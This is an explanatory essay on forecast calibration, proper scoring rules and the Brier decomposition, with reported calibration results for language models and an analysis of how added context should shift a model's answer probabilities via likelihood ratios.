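# Calibration and the direction in which context moves a model's answers

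## Calibration and the scoring of probability forecasts

Calibration is the agreement between a forecaster's probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather service is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which it forecasts a 30% chance of rain, and its other forecasts match the outcomes in the same way. Meteorologists developed the idea to check weather forecasts. Machine learning researchers now apply it to language models, which assign probabilities to pieces of text and can also include a probability in the text of an answer.

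A forecaster can be well calibrated while ignoring useful evidence. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, the chance of rain might be 65% after a wet day and only 15% after a dry one. A forecaster who announces 30% every evening is perfectly calibrated, because every day gets the same forecast and it rains on 30% of them. Yet the forecast ignores whether it rained that day, which is the most useful thing anyone in the town could know in the evening. The statistician Dawid described a case of this type in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). His forecaster estimates the chance of rain from the share of wet days so far, and the estimate settles on the long-run frequency. The forecaster passes the ordinary calibration test, but where rain is more likely after a wet day, he would fail the same test if it counted only the days that follow a wet day.

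We can judge a forecaster by whether its probabilities match the observed frequencies, and by whether they move in the right direction when it receives new information. The second test matters for language models because people often give them new information, such as a news report or a test result, and expect the answer to take account of it.

The 65% in the example is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. It is written $P(\text{rain tomorrow} \mid \text{rain today})$, where the bar means "given", and it equals the frequency of rain among days that follow a rainy day. A language model's forecast has the same form. The model gives a probability to each possible answer to a question, and together these probabilities are its answer distribution, $q(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, \text{context})$. Context is any text or information the model receives along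 with the question. On a four-option question, the answer distribution might be 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and a different context might change it.

A model's probabilities can be obtained in more than one way. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish between the probabilities a model computes for each next piece of text, the confidence it states when asked, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. A model can be well calibrated by one of these measures and badly by another, so a claim about its calibration applies only to the measure used. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, give an example from earlier work in which a model is told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time. The model correctly states that probability, but the probabilities it computes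 for generating "heads" or "tails" do not match it.

### What calibration requires

For an event that either happens or does not, write $Y = 1$ if it happens and $Y = 0$ if it does not, and let $p$ be the forecast. The definition in Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of the theory, comes to this:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid p = v) = v \quad \text{for every value } v \text{ that the forecaster uses.}$$

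The probability of rain is conditioned only on the forecast, so calibration constrains how often it rains among days that share a forecast, but not among days after rain, days in September, or any other group. Two forecasters can therefore give 60% and 30% for the same day and both be perfectly calibrated, because each number is correct on average over a different set of days.

Calibration does give people a number they can act on. Gopalan and Hu use the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose that carrying one on a dry day is a loss of 0.1 and getting wet without one is a loss of 0.9. Carrying it minimizes the expected loss whenever the chance of rain is at least 0.1, and a person with no other information can apply that threshold directly to a calibrated forecast. Relying on the forecast alone can be a mistake for someone who knows more. If the two losses were equal, the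 threshold would be 0.5, and a resident of the town above who relied on the constant 30% forecast would never carry an umbrella, even on days after rain, when the chance is 65%.

To check calibration, one groups the forecasts by their stated probability and compares each probability with how often the events in that group occurred. Here is an invented record of 1,000 forecasts.

| Forecast | Cases | Times the event happened | Observed frequency |
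|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | 40 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 300 | 150 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 120 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 75 | 0.75 |

The forecaster's probabilities are right for the unlikely events, too low at 0.4, and too high at 0.7 and 0.9. A plot of the last column against the first is called a reliability diagram; Dawid calls it the empirical calibration curve. With perfect calibration, every point lies on the diagonal. When the forecasts are a model's confidence in its own answers, points below the diagonal mean overconfidence and points above it mean underconfidence.

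When there are more than two possible answers, the strict definition requires that, among all cases where the model gave the same complete list of probabilities, each answer is correct as often as the list states. Few datasets are large enough to check this, because exact lists rarely recur, so researchers use weaker versions. One version checks only the top answer, for example whether the model's favourite answers were correct 60% of the time when it gave them 60%. A model that always gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 passes this test if the true frequencies are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, even though it has B and C the wrong way round. Another version checks each answer separately and would catch that error. It can still miss others, because cases that share a probability for A may differ in their probabilities for B and C, and errors in opposite directions then cancel. Most summary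 figures in the literature on language models concern the top answer. For instance, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, drew their calibration charts from all the answer options but computed their summary figure from the most likely option alone.

### Calibration error and its dependence on bins

That summary figure is usually the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between forecast and frequency. Real forecasts take many different values, so in practice one sorts them into ranges, or bins. If bin $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $N$ forecasts, with average forecast $f_k$ and observed frequency $o_k$, then

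$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\, \lvert f_k - o_k \rvert .$$

For the record in the table, with one bin for each forecast value, the ECE is $0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.15 = 0.065$. If the forecasts of 0.4 and 0.7 share a bin, their average forecast is 0.52 and their combined frequency is 0.54, so the two errors largely cancel and the ECE falls to 0.025. With a single bin for everything, it falls to 0.005, even though the forecasts are the same.

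Very narrow bins cause the opposite problem. A bin with one case has an observed frequency of 0 or 1, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster shows large gaps. Removing the bins does not help much either, because the exact calibration error is sensitive to tiny changes in the forecasts. Suppose the answer to half of a set of questions is yes, and a forecaster says 0.5 to all of them. Its calibration error is zero. If it instead says 0.501 where the answer is yes and 0.499 where it is no, every forecast is slightly better, but the exact calibration error jumps to 0.499. Gopalan and Hu consider this sensitivity one of the main defects of the measure.

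There is no standard choice of bins. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of forecasts in each. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) use ten bins of equal width in *ConfidenceBench* and note that the results are sensitive to the choice. Figures from different papers are therefore only loosely comparable.

### Proper scoring rules

A more basic problem is that calibration error does not reward forecasters for using what they know. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who knows that tomorrow's chance of rain is 65% can say 30% every day with no penalty in calibration error. Proper scoring rules fix this. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a proper scoring rule as one whose expected score is best when forecasters report the distribution they believe. The rule is strictly proper if no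 other report has an equally good expected score.

The oldest example comes from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, and his worry was that existing ways of grading forecasts tempted forecasters to play the system by predicting something other than what they thought would happen. His score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. In the form now usual for yes/no events,

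$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - Y_i)^2 ,$$

with 0 the best value and 1 the worst. Brier summed over both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his own figures are twice as large. That the score is strictly proper takes one line. If the event has probability $p$ and the forecaster reports $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)\,q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when $q = p$. Some scores lack this property. With the absolute difference $\lvert q - Y \rvert$ and $p = 0.7$, the expected penalty is $0.7 - 0.4q$, which is smallest at $q = 1$, so the forecaster does best by claiming certainty.

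The other common rule is the logarithmic score, which is $-\ln q$ if the event happens and $-\ln(1-q)$ if it does not. It is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident errors far more heavily than Brier's rule. If an event fails to happen after a forecast of 0.9, the penalty is 0.81 under Brier's rule and 2.3 under the logarithmic rule. After a forecast of 0.999, the penalties are 0.998 and 6.9, and after a forecast of exactly 1, the logarithmic penalty is infinite.

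### The parts of the Brier score

A single score mixes up different virtues. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to take the Brier score apart. Group the forecasts by value, so that every forecast in group $k$ equals $f_k$, and let $\bar{o}$ be the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. Then

$$\mathrm{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \; - \; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \; + \; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}} .$$

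The reliability term is calibration error with squares in place of absolute values, so a small value is good despite the name. Resolution is how much the observed frequencies differ between cases given different predictions, and a large value is good. Uncertainty depends only on the events. The formula comes from applying the identity for the expected score within each group, where the average score is $(f_k - o_k)^2 + o_k(1-o_k)$. Averaged over all the cases, the first term gives reliability and the second gives uncertainty minus resolution.

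In the town with 30% rain, uncertainty is $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$. Consider four forecasters there.

| Forecast after a wet day / after a dry day | Reliability term | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 / 0.30 (base rate) | 0 | 0 | 0.2100 |
| 0.65 / 0.15 (correct) | 0 | 0.0525 | 0.1575 |
| 0.85 / 0.05 (exaggerated) | 0.0190 | 0.0525 | 0.1765 |
| 0.15 / 0.65 (reversed) | 0.2500 | 0.0525 | 0.4075 |

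The base-rate forecaster has a single group, whose frequency is the base rate, so its reliability term and resolution are both zero. It is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one day from another. The third forecaster is miscalibrated but still scores better, because it responds to yesterday's weather in the right direction, though too strongly. The forecaster in the last row responds in the wrong direction, yet it has the same resolution as one that responds correctly, because resolution measures how far apart the groups' observed frequencies are, not which group received the higher forecast. The reliability term reveals the reversal in this small example because the forecast depends only on yesterday's weather.

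Brier's paper compares ten actual forecasts of rain with a constant forecast of 0.3. It rained on three of the ten occasions. The actual forecasts scored 0.19 on his doubled scale, and the constant forecast would have scored 0.42. Brier also remarked that a good match between forecasts and frequencies is not enough to show how useful the forecasts are, because one must also know how often the forecaster gives values near 0 or 1.

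DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, turned that remark into a theory. They called the base-rate forecaster "well-calibrated but clearly useless" and ranked calibrated forecasters by what they called refinement. Forecaster A is at least as refined as forecaster B if one could produce forecasts with B's record by adding random noise to A's. The base-rate forecaster is then the least refined of all, and one who always says 0 or 1 and is always right is the most refined. Many pairs of forecasters fall in between with neither more refined than the other, and a scoring rule is a way of ranking them anyway. DeGroot and Fienberg also proved that the score from any strictly proper rule splits into a part for calibration and a part for refinement, so the split does not hang on Brier's choice of squares. (Refinement in this sense combines Murphy's resolution and uncertainty.)

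Reliability is easier to achieve than resolution. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) repeats the old observation that reliable forecasts are easy to produce if they don't need any resolution. Foster and Hart (2022) go further in *Calibeating*, saying that a forecaster can always make its calibration score arbitrarily small, so anyone looking for expertise should use the Brier score instead. Reliability is also easier to repair. Given a record like the one in the first table, a user can read "0.9" as "0.75" from then on. This is recalibration, adjusting the output probabilities to match observed frequencies. But as Zhu and Ebert point out in notes on verifying weather forecasts, no such statistical correction can improve resolution. For example, if the forecaster said 0.3 on both kinds of day, replacing 0.3 with another number will not separate them.

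Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, applied the base-rate forecaster to language models in a simulation. They generated 100,000 questions of random difficulty with ten answers to each, where answers to harder questions were less likely to be correct, and then scored several artificial ways of assigning confidence to the answers. One always reported 0.5, and had an ECE of 0.00 and a Brier score of 0.25. A second reported the chance of success on each question but ignored which answer it was judging. It had an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 83%, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen correct answer more confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one 83% of the time (chance is 50%). These are good scores by the usual standards. Yet both methods scored zero on the measure that Xia and colleagues propose for whether confidence changes when the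 meaning of the answer changes. The second method does have resolution, but only because its confidence varies with the difficulty of the question.

### Sharpness subject to calibration

If calibration is easy to achieve and users want resolution, it is natural to ask for the boldest forecasts that are still calibrated. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) gave this advice its standard form in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*: maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of what happens afterwards, so a sharp forecaster of yes/no events mostly gives probabilities near 0 or 1. Among calibrated forecasters, sharpness and resolution go together, because each forecast equals the frequency of the event among the cases that received it, so forecasts far from the base rate mean frequencies far from it. Sharpness is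 worth little without calibration, since anyone can make their forecasts more extreme.

Their argument started from a simulation with forecasts of a quantity such as temperature. In each of 10,000 rounds, a number $\mu$, representing the current state of the atmosphere, is drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero. The outcome is then drawn from a bell curve centred on $\mu$ with variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows $\mu$ and forecasts that second curve. The "climatological" forecaster, who corresponds to the base-rate forecaster, ignores $\mu$ and always forecasts the long-run distribution, which has variance 2. The usual check at the time was to count how often outcomes fell in the lowest tenth of their forecast distribution, the next tenth and so on. If a forecaster is calibrated, each tenth should contain a tenth of the outcomes. Both forecasters passed, as did two others whose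 forecasts were distorted. Sharpness distinguishes the first two, because the ideal forecaster's distribution is narrower, with variance 1 rather than 2.

It does not always do so. Gneiting and colleagues also describe a "sign-biased" forecaster, who centres the forecast on $-\mu$ instead of $\mu$ and so responds to every piece of news in the wrong direction. These forecasts are as sharp as the ideal ones. They also meet two of the paper's three definitions of calibration, including the requirement that the forecasts, averaged over all rounds, match the long-run distribution of outcomes. Only the third definition, the check by tenths just described, rules them out. The advice therefore relies heavily on the condition "subject to calibration", and how much protection that condition gives depends on which definition is used.

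Dawid's paper contains a much stronger meaning of calibration. He considered a forecaster who is coherent, meaning that its probabilities obey the laws of probability, and who learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast. He proved that such a forecaster must be certain that it will be calibrated in the long run, both overall and on any infinite selection of days made using information available beforehand. The days after rain are one such selection. The base-rate forecaster in the opening example is calibrated overall but not on those days, when its average forecast is 0.30 and the observed frequency is 0.65. Dawid found the theorem uncomfortable because real forecasters are often miscalibrated, yet a coherent one could never admit that it might be. Testing on many selections has nevertheless lasted as a standard for judging forecasts from outside. A modern relative, multicalibration,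 requires calibration within each of many chosen groups of cases.

### How well calibrated language models are

In 2017, Chuan Guo, Geoff Pleiss, Yu Sun and Kilian Weinberger reported in the much-cited *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the networks of the day tended to be more confident than accurate. One standard repair is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a single constant, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. With a temperature of 2, a 90/10 split between two answers becomes 75/25. The order of the answers stays the same, so this is pure recalibration, which lowers the network's confidence without adding any information about which answer is right.

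Language models at first looked better. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. When the options were lettered and the model only had to choose a letter, the largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with size and with a few worked examples in the prompt. But replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration considerably worse. Models that had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward answers that people rate highly, seemed miscalibrated at first, but adjusting the temperature made them fairly well calibrated on several tests.

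Almost every model the public uses has gone through this later kind of training. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude from the literature that it harms calibration even as it raises accuracy, partly because most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer and so reward guessing. They also checked the technical reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures, though the GPT-4 report had included some. Evidence on current models therefore comes mostly from outside researchers, who generally ask the model to state its confidence.

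Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their chosen answer and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard material, such as logic puzzles from the US law school entrance test, but most were underconfident on easy science questions. Studies of people have long found the same pattern, which would result if confidence varied too little with difficulty.

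One of the six sets can test that explanation because its correct probabilities are known. Each question gives the model a person's sex and minimum age. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is right to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supply the true probability. For the one-year window, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true figure was 9.6%. The five models marketed as "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had an average ECE of 0.037 on this set, against 0.150 for the six ordinary chat models. Michael and colleagues also measured how fast overconfidence grew as the questions became harder. The coefficient for Claude Haiku 3 was 0.996. Since accuracy on this task falls roughly one for one with difficulty, a coefficient near 1 means that the model's stated confidence hardly changed between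 a one-year window and a twenty-year one. DeepSeek-R1, with a coefficient of 0.053, lowered its confidence almost as much as it should have. On this set, the better-calibrated group of models was also the group whose confidence changed with the relevant detail in the question.

Newer models do better on some tests. ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 unpublished four-option questions to 15 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 and 3.1. Some questions were deliberately unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier score, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Guessing at random with 25% confidence every time would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse.

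ffrench-Constant and colleagues read these scores as measures of calibration, which is not quite right, because the Brier score also contains resolution and uncertainty. Their human volunteer shows the difference. The volunteer scored 0.105, practically level with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but answered only 70.5% of the questions correctly against the model's 82.7%. By Murphy's formula, uncertainty was about 0.208 for the person and 0.143 for the model. To arrive at the same score, the person must have made up the difference by a better combination of calibration and resolution. Resolution minus the reliability term comes to roughly 0.10 for the volunteer and 0.04 for the model. The model knew more answers, and the volunteer had a better sense of which answers were right.

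Calibration can still fail badly on unfamiliar and difficult work. For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, in August 2026. The model chose conjectures it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling and stated a probability for each. The researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly posed, and the model worked on the remaining 87 until September 1.

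| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 |

The stated probabilities add up to almost 54 solutions, but the model found nine, each with a computer-checked proof. Although the solutions are a remarkable mathematical result, the forecasts were very poorly calibrated. The ECE was 0.513, and because every band errs in the same direction, no choice of bins would change it much. The probabilities were still informative. A solved problem had a higher stated probability than an unsolved one about 71% of the time, and the 17 problems rated 0.75 or above included four of the nine that were solved. These results come from one model in one field, on problems of its own choosing, with only nine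 successes.

Murphy's formula splits the table's Brier score of 0.351 into a reliability term of about 0.267 plus uncertainty of 0.093, minus resolution of 0.010. Recalibration could remove the reliability term. Replacing each stated probability with the share of problems solved in its band would lower the score to about 0.083, though this figure is optimistic because the correction uses the outcomes themselves. A forecaster who knew only that about one problem in ten would be solved, and gave that probability for all 87, would have scored 0.093.

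## What it means for context to move an answer distribution in a direction

To judge whether a model's answer moves the right way, we compare its change with the change in the correct answer. Take the town where it rains on 30% of days, but on 65% of the days that follow a wet one. Someone asks a model for the chance of rain tomorrow, then asks again after adding that it rained today. The correct probability rises from 0.30 to 0.65, a true shift of +0.35. If the model's own probability rises from 0.30 to 0.50, the model shift is +0.20. We could also ask the model how the news changed its answer. Its reply, for example that the news raised the chance of rain by about 20 points, is the reported shift.

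In symbols, let $x$ be the question, $a$ an answer, $c$ the context at the start (which may be empty) and $c'$ the context after the addition. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}}(a) = P(a \mid x, c') - P(a \mid x, c), \qquad \Delta_{\text{model}}(a) = q(a \mid x, c') - q(a \mid x, c).$$

Here $P$ is how often the answer is correct among all cases with that question and context, and $q$ is the probability the model gives that answer. The reported shift is whatever the model states, which may be a number or only "up" or "down", so it has no formula. Nobody can look up $P$ for one-off events such as elections, so experiments use substitutes such as human judgements of whether a piece of evidence makes an answer more or less likely.

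Any two of these shifts can agree while the third differs. The table shows three ways a model might respond to the news that it rained today.

| What the model does | True shift | Model shift | Reported shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves correctly, describes the move wrongly | up (0.30 to 0.65) | up (0.30 to 0.50) | down |
| Moves the wrong way, describes the correct move | up (0.30 to 0.65) | down (0.30 to 0.20) | up |
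| Moves the wrong way, describes its own move accurately | up (0.30 to 0.65) | down (0.30 to 0.20) | down |

"Awareness" of direction could therefore mean two things. It could mean that the model responds correctly, so that the model shift has the same sign as the true shift. It could also mean that the model correctly reports which way the context moves its answer, and this report has to be checked against the model shift. The model in the last row is aware in this second sense, even though its forecast got worse. The model in the middle row describes well what rain today means for rain tomorrow, but that description is false of its own forecast. For this reason, experiments on self-report have to measure the model shift separately.

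### Yes/no questions and the likelihood ratio

When the only possible answers are yes and no, the direction is the sign of the change in the probability of yes, because the two probabilities sum to one.

In research on the inside of neural networks, "direction" has another meaning, which is the direction of a vector in the space of a model's internal states. Zhang and Lin (2026), in *Simulated Adoption*, measured the angle between the change that a misleading context makes to a model's internal state and the vector that represents the correct answer. In three small models the two were close to perpendicular, yet the score of the correct answer fell sharply. We therefore cannot infer from this angle whether an answer's probability rose or fell.

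Bayes' rule gives the correct sign. Write $H$ for the answer "yes" and $E$ for the added information, and use odds (the probability of yes divided by the probability of no) in place of probabilities:

$$\ln\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \ln\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} + \ln\frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}.$$

The fraction in the last term is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the information if the answer is yes divided by its probability if the answer is no. Odds rise whenever the probability rises, so the correct probability goes up if the ratio is above 1, goes down if it is below 1, and stays the same if it is 1. In the town, 65% of rainy days come after a wet day, while 15% of dry days do. The ratio is about 4.33, which turns odds of 3 to 7 into odds of 13 to 7, or a probability of 0.65.

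The starting probability does not appear in the last term. A model that begins at 0.50 instead of 0.30 is wrong about the town's climate, but the same news should still raise its forecast, to 0.81. So for a yes/no question we can grade the direction of an update without checking whether the starting probability was correct, provided it was not 0 or 1.

Philosophers of science call this relation confirmation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) separates two senses of the word. Evidence confirms a hypothesis in the "relevance" sense if it raises the hypothesis's probability, and in the "firmness" sense if it leaves that probability high. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a disease, and that a test detects 90% of cases but also comes up positive for 5% of healthy people. The likelihood ratio is 18, and a positive result raises the probability of disease from 0.1%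 to about 1.8%. The result confirms the disease in the relevance sense but not in the firmness sense, because the patient still almost certainly does not have it.

Rudolf Carnap analysed in detail the difference between raising a hypothesis's probability and making it highly probable, but he confused the two in the first edition of his book on probability. He admitted this in the preface to the second edition, as Salmon recounts in *Confirmation and Relevance*. Salmon also notes that a hypothesis might gain support from one observation after another while its probability never exceeds one quarter. The confusion is easy to repeat with language models, because most benchmarks score only the top answer. If a model correctly answers "healthy" both before and after seeing a test result, we cannot tell from its score whether its probability of disease rose, fell or stayed the same.

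In the relevance sense of direction, if a piece of evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis, its absence must lower it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a forensic psychiatrist who treats a child's report of abuse as evidence of the father's guilt, but would have treated a denial as evidence of guilt too. The report and the denial cannot both raise the probability of guilt, though it could be high after either one.

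### More than two answers

With three or more answers, the direction depends on what we compare an answer with. Suppose a context changes a distribution as follows.

| Answer | Before | After | After divided by before |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.0 |

Suppose context changes a model's probabilities for answers A, B and C from 50%, 30% and 20% to 45%, 15% and 40%. A has lost 5 points, but its odds have improved against B, from 5:3 to 3:1, and worsened against C, from 5:2 to 9:8. Whether the context counted for or against A therefore depends on which alternative A is compared with.

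If these changes are correct by Bayes' rule, the last column is proportional to the likelihoods, which are the probabilities of the context given each answer. An answer gains probability when its likelihood is above the average for all the answers, weighted by their starting probabilities. A second forecaster who agrees about the likelihoods but starts with 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10 should end with about 0.25, 0.48 and 0.27, so A goes up. Two forecasters can therefore agree about the likelihoods and still be right to move A in opposite directions.

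Unlike a yes/no question, a question with several possible answers requires us to know the model's starting distribution before we can work out whether the probability of one answer should have risen or fallen. Pairwise odds avoid this difficulty, because the ratio of two answers' likelihoods determines which way their odds should move, whatever the starting distribution.

Pairwise odds are also how *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes what happens when some source proposes an answer $v$ to a model. If $q$ is the distribution before and $p$ the distribution after, then for any other answer $y$

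$$\ln\frac{p(v)}{p(y)} = (1 + \alpha)\,\ln\frac{q(v)}{q(y)} + \phi .$$

The term $\phi$ is the push toward the proposed answer, and $\alpha$ is how far the model sharpens or flattens the preferences it already had. If a reader follows Bayes' rule, and their source is equally likely to propose any of the wrong answers when it errs, then $\alpha = 0$ and $\phi$ equals the log likelihood ratio. With $\alpha = -0.5$, odds of 4 to 1 between two answers the source didn't mention shrink to 2 to 1. The model might therefore move correctly toward $v$ and still change the odds between other answers without any evidence about them.

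How a source's recommendation of $v$ should move the answer distribution depends on how reliable the source is. Suppose there are four options, and the source is right 70% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other three. It then names $v$ with probability 0.7 when $v$ is correct and 0.1 when another option is correct, a likelihood ratio of 7. If the source is right only 10% of the time, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.3, so its recommendation should make $v$ less probable.

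A single context can also raise the probabilities of several competing answers at once. In a two-coin example from the Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2005), one piece of evidence raises the probabilities of two rival hypotheses from 1/4 to 1/2 each. Learning that the first coin landed heads would do this for "both heads" and "heads, then tails". Salmon notes that scientists face the same situation whenever a new measurement fits several of the curves they are considering. A rise in one answer's probability is therefore weak evidence that the model's answers reflect what the context supports, unless we also look at how the probabilities of rival answers changed.

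### Direction and size

Philosophers' measures of confirmation all give the same direction for a change in probability, but they often differ on its size. For example, a move from 0.50 to 0.60 is larger than a move from 0.01 to 0.05 when measured by the difference between the two probabilities, but smaller when measured by their ratio.

| Measure | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in probability | +0.10 | +0.04 |
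| Log of the ratio of probabilities | +0.18 | +1.61 |
| Change in log odds | +0.41 | +1.65 |
| Share of the available room used | +0.20 | +0.04 |

Every entry is positive, but the second move is smaller than the first by two of the measures and several times larger by the other two. A claim that one context moved a model more than another therefore means little unless we know the measure. By Bayes' rule, the correct change in log odds equals the log likelihood ratio, so log odds are the natural scale for judging whether a model moved too far or not far enough.

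The last row of the table matters near the ends of the scale. A forecast of 0.90 can rise by only 0.10 but can fall by 0.90. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) counts an update as appropriate if the predicted risk rises on worsening evidence and falls on improving evidence, and it corrects for this difference in room before comparing the strength of upward and downward moves. A model that already gives 100% cannot go higher, so an unchanged answer after supporting evidence does not show whether the evidence affected the model.

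That problem comes up in Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, which measures movement where only the correct direction is known. A typical item might start from wet ground and passers-by with umbrellas, which suggest rain, and then mention a water-splashing festival nearby, which weakens the suggestion. Each hypothesis comes with one sentence that strengthens it and one that weakens it. If $p_0$ is the model's starting probability and $p_+$ and $p_-$ are its probabilities after the two sentences, the average movement in the right direction is

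$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(p_+ - p_0) + (p_0 - p_-)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_+ - p_-).$$

The starting probability cancels out, which makes the score convenient but can hide errors. A model that starts at 0.50 and drops to 0.45 with the strengthening sentence and to 0.10 with the weakening one scores +17.5 points, although half of its updates went the wrong way. These reversals need to be counted separately. When Jhang introduced the new sentence with "Someone said that" instead of presenting it as something learned, the average movement shrank in 13 of 15 model set-ups. In seven of them reversals also became more common, so smaller updates in response to hearsay don't fully explain the change.

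Some measures of the effect of context have no sign at all. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, define the persuasion score of a context $c$ as

$$\psi(c) = \sum_a p(a \mid c)\,\ln\frac{p(a \mid c)}{p(a)},$$

where $p(a)$ and $p(a \mid c)$ are the model's probabilities without and with the context. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is zero if the context changes nothing and positive otherwise. Their susceptibility score belongs to the subject of a question, such as a country whose capital the model has to name. It is the average persuasion score over many contexts, and it equals the mutual information between context and answer: how much, on average, knowing the context reduces uncertainty about what the model will answer.

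Neither score shows which way a context moves the answer. Suppose two contexts are equally common, one favourable to "yes" and one unfavourable. If a model's probability of "yes" moves from 0.50 to 0.80 on the favourable context and to 0.20 on the unfavourable one, each persuasion score is 0.193 and so is the susceptibility. A model that moves to 0.20 on the favourable context and to 0.80 on the unfavourable one gets the same three numbers. Resolution has the same defect, as the reversed rain forecasts showed.

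Experiments by Du and colleagues suggest that a context can change a model's answer distribution a lot without moving it toward what the context says. They tested Pythia models, a family of small open models, on 122 kinds of factual question, and compared contexts that got a model to repeat the answer they contained with contexts that left its original answer unchanged. The successful contexts had higher persuasion scores, meaning they changed the distribution more, by a statistically significant margin for 59% of the kinds of question when the questions were open, but for only 34% when they were yes/no.

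### Cases that strain the definition

Two pieces of information can each raise the probability of an answer and together lower it. Suppose each of two friends has a 10% chance of phoning today, independently of the other. The chance that exactly one of them phones is 18%. If we learn that the first friend has phoned, it rises to 90%, and learning instead that the second has phoned has the same effect. If we learn that both have phoned, it falls to zero. News of the second friend's call therefore raises the probability when we know nothing about the first friend, and lowers it when we know the first has phoned. "The direction of a context" is shorthand, because a direction belongs to a change from one stated context to another. The directions of separate pieces of evidence do not simply add up. Log likelihood ratios do add when the pieces of evidence are independent given each possible answer,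 but the two calls do not meet that condition.

Simpson's paradox illustrates the same point with data. It is named after the statistician Edward Simpson, who published figures in 1951 that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) reproduces.

| Recovered | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 8 of 13 (61.5%) | 4 of 7 (57.1%) |
| Women | 12 of 27 (44.4%) | 2 of 5 (40.0%) |
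| Everyone | 20 of 40 (50%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |

If a patient's sex is unknown, learning whether they were treated doesn't change their chance of recovery, which is 50% either way. But among both men and women, treated patients recover more often than untreated ones. This happens because men recover more often than women and most of the treated patients were women, which lowers the average for the treated group. The association can even reverse. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a higher share of known cases died in Italy than in China, yet within every age group the share was higher in China.

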